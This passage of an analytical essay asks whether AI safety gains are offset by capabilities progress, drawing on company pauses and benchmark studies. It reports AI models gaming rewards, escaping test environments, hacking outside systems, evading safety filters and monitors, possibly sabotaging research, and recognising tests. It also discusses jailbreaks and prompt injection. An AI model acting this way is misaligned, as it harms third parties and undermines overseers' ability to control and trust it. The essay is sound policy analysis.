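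He expects studies of how existing systems behave to be mostly parallel, because many people can observe a model at once. He expects theory to be more serial. In his reading of the history of science, fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation has to learn before somebody can replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a large increase in money and talent in the final five years won't be enough. He is more favourable to some theoretical research on how agents reason, even though it might also advance capabilities, because it makes progress on the serial part.

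One commenter argued that researchers can easily persuade themselves that their own work does more good than harm, because most of the ways it might help alignment lie in the future.

### Whether safety research needs newer models

Early safety research may also be worth little because the systems it concerns don't exist yet. In *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala asked why so few people considered the case for doing capabilities research early. He had given up working on AI strategy because any of his assumptions about advanced AI could turn out to be wrong and make the work useless. Research on language models, by contrast, became possible once somebody had built them.

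Those models also provided examples of problems that had been hypothetical. When people asked InstructGPT about something it didn't know, it produced confident nonsense. A company that only wants accurate answers has a commercial reason to fix that. Sotala suggested that capabilities research would go more slowly now than later, when researchers would have more computing power. Starting early would then give alignment researchers longer to study each kind of system, whereas starting late might lead to a sudden spurt in capabilities.

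Like Christiano's defence of RLHF, this argument works only if an early start slows later progress. One commenter saw nothing else that would delay progress for years, and compared an early start to having all the alignment researchers hibernate for that long.

Another commenter put the choice in made-up numbers. Researchers could have ten years before powerful AI arrives, with the right kind of system to study only in the last two, or six years with such a system throughout. Let a year with the system be worth w years without it:

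ten-year schedule = 8 + 2w

six-year schedule = 6w

The two are equal when w is 2, so the shorter schedule is better if access to the right system more than doubles a year's progress. But adding up years this way is valid only if they are interchangeable, which Soares denies. If one project needs eight years of sequential work and access to the system doesn't shorten it, the six-year schedule fails however large w is.

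Sotala's case was probably stronger before language models became powerful. Someone replying to his post already argued in 2022 that researchers could do a lot with the existing models and didn't need AI to advance further.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has applied similar reasoning to pauses. She thinks alignment improves through feedback, as researchers see a model misbehave, correct it and check the result. Writing when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, she objected that a pause would stop researchers from testing their ideas on anything stronger. She counts the years before GPT-3 as the last "pause", because alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study. They produced mostly theory, which she thinks helped very little and may have misled people.

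Belrose also expects a pause to create an overhang. If companies stop training larger models while ch performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much performance after ten years. If companies then resumed all at once, capabilities could jump suddenly, leaving little time to notice and correct problems. She adds that research might move to countries with looser rules.

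Her objections are much stronger against a moratorium lasting years than against the weeks-long pauses that companies made in 2026. At the rate she assumes, chips improve by only about 1% in two weeks. Researchers can also go on studying any model that a company has already trained.

### The case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in detail in 2026 for being able to slow AI down. Developers need time to make each generation of AI safe enough before they build the next one. Some people oppose any slowdown even though they accept that, in realistic circumstances, humanity might survive only by slowing down. He says their plan for those circumstances amounts to dying. He wants companies and governments at least to develop the means to slow down, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger becomes stronger.

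A single company can slow down in two ways. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this only for as long as the lead lasts, which may not be long in a close race. It can also drop out of the race and give its safety research away. That takes more courage and leaves the other companies as dangerous as before, except where they use the research.

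Companies or countries can also slow down together. Carlsmith argues that even a selfish country might prefer to go slowly, as long as it expects the same from its rival. Many people assume instead that slowing down together is hopeless because each side would race whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds a superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense against a rival that is racing, because winning lowers the risk and gives your country more influence over what follows. But against a rival that is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

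This makes expectations important, because a country that announces its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to race. But both countries have to believe something like these figures. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% may race anyway, and Carlsmith accepts that false beliefs of this kind can make the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

He also warns that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He still thinks slowing down is worth serious effort, but he rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for it, because they would then have less to do with the time a pause gave them.

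### What a month buys when AI does the research

In an earlier essay on automated alignment research, Carlsmith argues that human researchers would be too slow and too few to keep up if AI systems take over capabilities research. He therefore hopes for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could help build one.

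Suppose such a system works 20 times as fast as people. Each of the 25-year projects in Soares's model would then take 15 months. But if five of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments that don't speed up, the project would take six years, with one year of thinking and five of waiting. The system would then do about four months of human-pace research each month, instead of 20.

The same systems would probably speed up capabilities research too, and might do so first. A capabilities researcher can often judge an experiment by whether a score went up. Researchers can also test some alignment work by experiment, but for other alignment questions they can only reason about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith expects this conceptual work to be harder to automate. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. Much of the theory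 that Soares considers serial is conceptual, so AI may be slowest to help with the research that has the least time to spare.

An AI system might also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. If nobody can tell whether it has done so, a month of its work may be worth nothing. Even if the system is trustworthy, a company may not give it enough time or computing power, which Carlsmith considers an extremely serious way for the plan to fail. Automation could make this more likely, because if an AI can do a month of human work in a day and a half, a company under pressure may decide to wait only that long.

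### Rules that turn safeguards into permission

Some AI companies have written policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards during development and before release. Completing those safeguards makes the model safer and also removes the obstacle to releasing it.

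This can be good policy, because everyone who wants the model released then has a reason to help with safety. The Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of the company's rules gives the example of defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its safety training forbids. Anthropic needed strong defences to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and building the defences took work from many departments with other priorities. The employee believes the company would not have reached the same standard without something very like its published policy.

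Such a rule is also much better than none, because a company has to wait while a model's risk is above the limit. But the rule limits only the risk, so the company can use up any margin that safety research creates. If the limit is 1% and a new safeguard cuts the risk to 0.5%, the company can build a more powerful model that brings it back to 1%.

Total risk can even rise. If each model carries a separate 1% risk, three releases carry a combined risk of about 3%. If better safeguards let the company release five models that pass the test in the same period, the combined risk is about 5%, although every model complied with the rule. A limit on the company's total risk would prevent this, but total risk would be harder to measure.

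In August 2026, Anthropic came close to saying openly that safety measures give it permission to continue development. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause on its own if its safeguards weren't strong enough, although it could always revise the policy if rivals didn't hold themselves to similar commitments. The new version drops this implied pledge. Anthropic now publishes assessments of the risk from its models, a plan for improving its safeguards, and separate recommendations for the whole industry.

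The employee who led the rewrite says the old policy's next levels would probably have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models were reasonably likely to reach those levels within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to have the protection ready without something like a pause, possibly for years, while other companies carried on.

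The old rule also distorted the company's judgement. Finding that a model was above a threshold might have forced Anthropic to stop work, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model was below it or that the safeguards were nearly ready. The employee doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of this, but a strict rule can lead a company to report less risk without making its models any safer.

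In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to take time for safety later, so nobody gained any time. The change supports the premise that competition makes slack hard to keep. Anthropic loosened the rule because it expected too little progress on safety, not because earlier progress had made the rule less necessary, so the change is weaker evidence about how companies use safety gains.

The employee also predicted that this kind of policy would not cause any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's actions would test that prediction within six months.

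### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic still slowed some of its own work that spring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic trains its models partly on tasks that earn rewards, and this model had learned to add excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

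By spring, Anthropic's staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month. It rebuilt its review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and brought the flagged ones back only after fixing them. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

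Anthropic moved time from its products to safety before the incidents that brought it public criticism in July, which counts against the claim that competition leaves companies no room to hold back. The work probably also made training more effective, because some of the flagged tasks were broken and needed fixing anyway.

A later experiment suggests that the freeze had a real safety benefit. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models tested in the cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. But the experiment exaggerates what the freeze could have prevented, because it used only flawed environments, which made up a small part of Anthropic's normal training. The company also suspects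 that the flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research computing clusters. It then paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward, on the latest models it meant to release.

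OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to attack its own defences in search of weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. If a monitor detects what looks like a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company gave up engineering margin to gain safety, whereas the usual argument about slack is that capabilities progress uses up safety gains. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure systems first, while many other projects waited.

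On 7 August, before all this was finished, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". But Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually.

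The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security and safety requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

The delay went to safety work, and the resulting safeguards then allowed a bigger training run and the release of a more dangerous model. The rule was meant to work this way, and critics of safety research also predict this pattern. It is less clear whether the safeguards kept up with the added danger. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for hacking, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's greater skill would cancel this improvement if each request it failed to refuse did 4.8 times as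 much damage on average as with Sol.

OpenAI gives no estimate of the damage. Besides the refusals, it limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and monitors what the model does. In another test, designed to tempt models into attacking the systems around them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

If OpenAI would have released Astra anyway, the pause was probably a clear gain, because without it Astra would have come out earlier and with weaker protection. The Anthropic employee's prediction still holds if "significant" means months or more. OpenAI did slow down on its own, partly because of its policy, but it resumed its largest training run within about two months of the Hugging Face attack.

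### Anthropic's paused training environments

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside organisation testing the models' hacking ability had left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal tests, and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

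The company used that time to build a detector that can spot a model trying to escape from a test, block the attempt and alert a person. It also built a version for use in training, adjusted to avoid teaching models how to evade detection. It moved its most dangerous tests to better-isolated systems and asked outside testers to adopt new precautions.

By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved detector. Anthropic therefore did not restart everything once it had one new safeguard, which counts against the argument that capabilities progress uses up what safety research gains. But the pause also set back safety work, because the suspended tests helped measure how dangerous the models were.

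Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly misaligned the models were. This means that it had less risk margin than it thought. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules. But it says that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their rewards both become harder as models advance, which supports the premise that newer systems are harder to keep safe.

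Anthropic distinguishes between one company putting safety ahead of speed and the industry agreeing to slow down together, and it supports both. Amodei's September call for companies to pace their progress did not gain any time by itself, but it could make restraint more attractive to other companies if they believed it, as in Carlsmith's example of the two countries.

### OpenAI's September pause

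OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer. IANS (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, instead linked the pause to an agent that got round the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

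OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The agents' discoveries also helped people outside the company, since one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

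As in August, OpenAI spent the time on safety and then treated the resulting safeguards as permission to continue. It decided for itself when they were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

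Eleven days is far too short to develop the kind of theory that Soares thinks alignment needs. OpenAI spent the pause mostly on work that many people or agents can do at once. If its agents searched for escape routes 20 times as fast as human testers, they could have done about seven months of searching in that time. Engineers can confirm an escape route by trying it, but they have no comparable test for a new theory of alignment. An 11-day pause would therefore do much less for that research, even with the same agents.

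## What measurements show about the net effect on safety

The companies' pauses in 2026 produced better safeguards for particular models. It is harder to say whether AI systems have become safer overall as safety research and capabilities both advanced, because the total number of failures can rise even when the failure rate per task falls.

### Risk per task and total risk

Suppose an AI system fails dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks a year. It then fails dangerously 1,000 times a year. Better safety methods cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, but the system has also become cheaper and more capable, so people now give it 30 million tasks a year. Dangerous failures rise to 3,000 a year, even though each task is a tenth as likely to end in one.

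The harm each failure does can change too:

total harm = tasks × failures per task × average harm per failure

If a system that used to draft emails now manages bank accounts, the average failure might do five times as much damage. With three times as many failures, total harm would be 15 times what it was. It would have fallen only if the average failure did less than a third as much damage as before.

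Most safety tests measure only the middle term, failures per task. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 worse than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 tests of how AI agents behave and says that few tests give more weight to more severe failures. Without such weights, a model could score better by making fewer trivial mistakes even if its serious ones got worse.

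### The "Safetywashing" study

Even a real fall in failures per task may owe nothing to safety research. If a new model gives fewer false answers, its developer may have found a way to make it more honest, or may just have trained a larger model that knows more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to tell the two apart. Their title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

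1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests), covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average score was 0 and the variance was 1.
2. They combined each model's 12 results into one capabilities score, using principal component analysis. This method gives each benchmark a weight, and chooses the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1.) With three equally weighted benchmarks, each weight would be 0.58, so a model with results of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 would get 0.58 × 3 = 1.7. The real capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
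3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

For n models without ties, the measure of agreement is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer:

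| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of different groups (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

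Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, so the first three safety benchmarks ranked the models much as another capability test would. Around half of all the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

The scoring method can decide which group a test falls into. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right, while another is 95% confident and gets 95% right. Confidence matches accuracy in both models, so both have a calibration error of 0. The Brier score, another common measure, adds a term for uncertainty. In its simplest form, this term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second. Lower is better, so the more knowledgeable model gets the better score. In the study, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for rankings by calibration error.

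A developer can therefore improve its results on many safety benchmarks without doing any safety research. The improvement may still be real, since people are better off with a model that makes fewer false claims, whatever the cause. In such cases, capabilities work adds to safety. But the last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. More capable models flatter users more and contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that greater capability can improve many safety properties without lowering overall risk.

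They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models alone won't solve. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay responding partly to this advice, adds that the solutions should work better as computing power grows. One example is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other and a longer exchange should give people more reason to trust the result. A commenter mentions RLHF, where a larger reward model is harder for the language model to fool. With methods like these, a company could use cheaper computing to improve safety as well as capability, if it chose to.

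*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* agrees that safety is in some ways a capability, which improves as developers put more resources into it, but doesn't expect it to improve fast enough without deliberate effort. Airlines and their passengers had strong reasons to want safe flights, yet deaths per kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. The essay expects AI to make comparable progress in about a decade. Deaths per kilometre also measure only the risk per task, so if people had flown 100 times as far each year by the end of those 50 years, annual deaths would not have fallen.

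### Newer tests of the benchmarks

The models in "Safetywashing" are now old, but later studies have found further reasons to be wary of safety scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. One score from BBQ, a popular bias test, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

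Agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, raise the same problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score on the benchmark's main measure is:

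F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beat five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but it was among the easiest to hijack with instructions hidden in material it read. Because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, an incompetent model can score well. If its developer made it more capable without changing how often it attempts harmful tasks, its safety score would fall.

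Wang and colleagues also found that, among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding 19 models weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true relationship may not have changed. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 after a similar expansion. An apparent trade-off between safety and capability in a few models can easily disappear in a larger sample.

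The developer seemed to matter more. Among models of similar measured capability, it accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results and more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are uncertain because there were only a few models per developer. The capability measure also covered knowledge rather than skill at using tools. Still, the results suggest that a company's choices can make a model safer or less safe than others of similar ability.

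Other reviews report mixed evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety improvements are only partly correlated, and reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* mentions preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Both could be true if safety training works but capability gains partly undo it, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument about slack is right. But differences in how companies train their models could also explain these results.

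### Comparing each model with its predecessor

The most useful comparisons give the same test to an old and a new model from the same company. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine product families, using 40 scenarios that test whether agents break rules to get a result. The new model misbehaved less often than its predecessor in five families and more often in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large for chance to explain easily. If safety reliably improved with each generation, the new model should have done better in closer to all nine families.

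*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) used a narrower test of how well models apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 and 0.11 points respectively. The models in each pair differ in size as well as age, so these comparisons are better evidence about capability than about progress over time.

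Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far, based on an automated audit. Its largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. But it invented facts slightly more often, even though it was more accurate overall.

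Claude Opus 5.5 followed two months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model has the best audit results yet, over thousands of simulated scenarios, and is much less likely than recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is more mixed. In long conversations, the model handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but was worse on surveillance and influence operations. As a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

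Fewer comparisons are available for OpenAI's models. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model's alignment was similar to its predecessors', with a small extra risk because it was a better agent. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused far more hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. At that limit of 1 in 10,000, which is the improved failure rate in the example at the start of this section, 30 million responses could include up to 3,000 attempts. If the rate stays the same, the number of attempts rises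 as people use the models more.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The rating doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people. In principle, it combines what the tests measure with how capable the models are and how the company uses and safeguards them, so it comes closer to measuring total risk than any benchmark does.

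The series began with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. The later ratings come mostly from system cards, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards:

| Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | very low, but not completely negligible |
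| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | very low |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | very low |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | low |
| Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | low |

Anthropic gave Opus 5 a "very low" rating because it had rated Fable 5 that way, Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests had found no new worrying behaviour. It changed the rating to "low" in August, between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5 kept the new rating, although it had the best audit results of any Claude model.

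The new rating doesn't show that the models became more dangerous between July and September. The incidents had already happened when Anthropic released Opus 5, and some dated back to April. The company may have been underestimating the risk. If so, the earlier ratings in the table were probably too low, and readers can't infer the trend from them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases the rating on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could produce excellent audit results without being any safer in use.

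The labels are also imprecise. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, where it had written "low" instead of the main text's "very low". Because the labels have no numbers attached, the risk could double without changing the label. The company has acknowledged differences within a label. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

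*Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier release, offers a simple explanation for the upward drift. It says alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so risk is rising even though no disaster has happened. Anthropic's ratings fit this account, but they don't show whether the alignment work made capabilities grow faster, which is what the argument about slack claims.

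### The missing comparison

Any offset fraction for AI would rest on an estimate of what would have happened without the safety research. In the example at the start of this section, the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the system fails 3,000 times in 30 million tasks. How much of the gain was lost depends on how many tasks people would have given it at the old failure rate:

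| Tasks without the safety research | Failures without it | Failures with it, if use hadn't changed | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 500 | 0.56 |
| 3 million | 3,000 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 |

In the first row, people would have used the system just as much without the research, so the research prevented 27,000 failures. In the last row, people would have trusted the less reliable system with only a million tasks in total, so the research led to 2,000 extra failures. All real-world test results and usage figures would be the same in both cases.

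A developer could test a new model in the lab with its predecessor's safeguards and count the extra failures. This would show what the new safeguards achieve on that model, but not what the developer would have done without them. It might have released a weaker model or delayed the release.

The tests also change from one model to the next. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. A critique on LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic raised one of its thresholds for judging models and described the change as a clarification. Opus 4.8 fell short of the new threshold, but readers can't tell from that whether it would have reached the old one. Some changes are improvements, because models outgrow old tests, but they make it harder to track risk over several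 years.

Most of the detailed figures come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself. Outside organisations also take part, and METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model added little risk by speeding up AI research. But these outside checks cover only specific claims about certain models.

Comparing companies might be the best substitute for observing what would have happened without a safety advance. Researchers could measure the effect of seat-belt laws partly because American states passed them in different years. Similarly, if one AI company adopted a new safeguard two years before its rivals, researchers could see whether it then built and released more powerful models than they did. With so few companies, though, a single unusual one could determine the result, and the first to adopt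 a safeguard may be more cautious in other ways. Researchers would also need to know how often each company's models fail, how many tasks they perform, and how much harm the failures cause.
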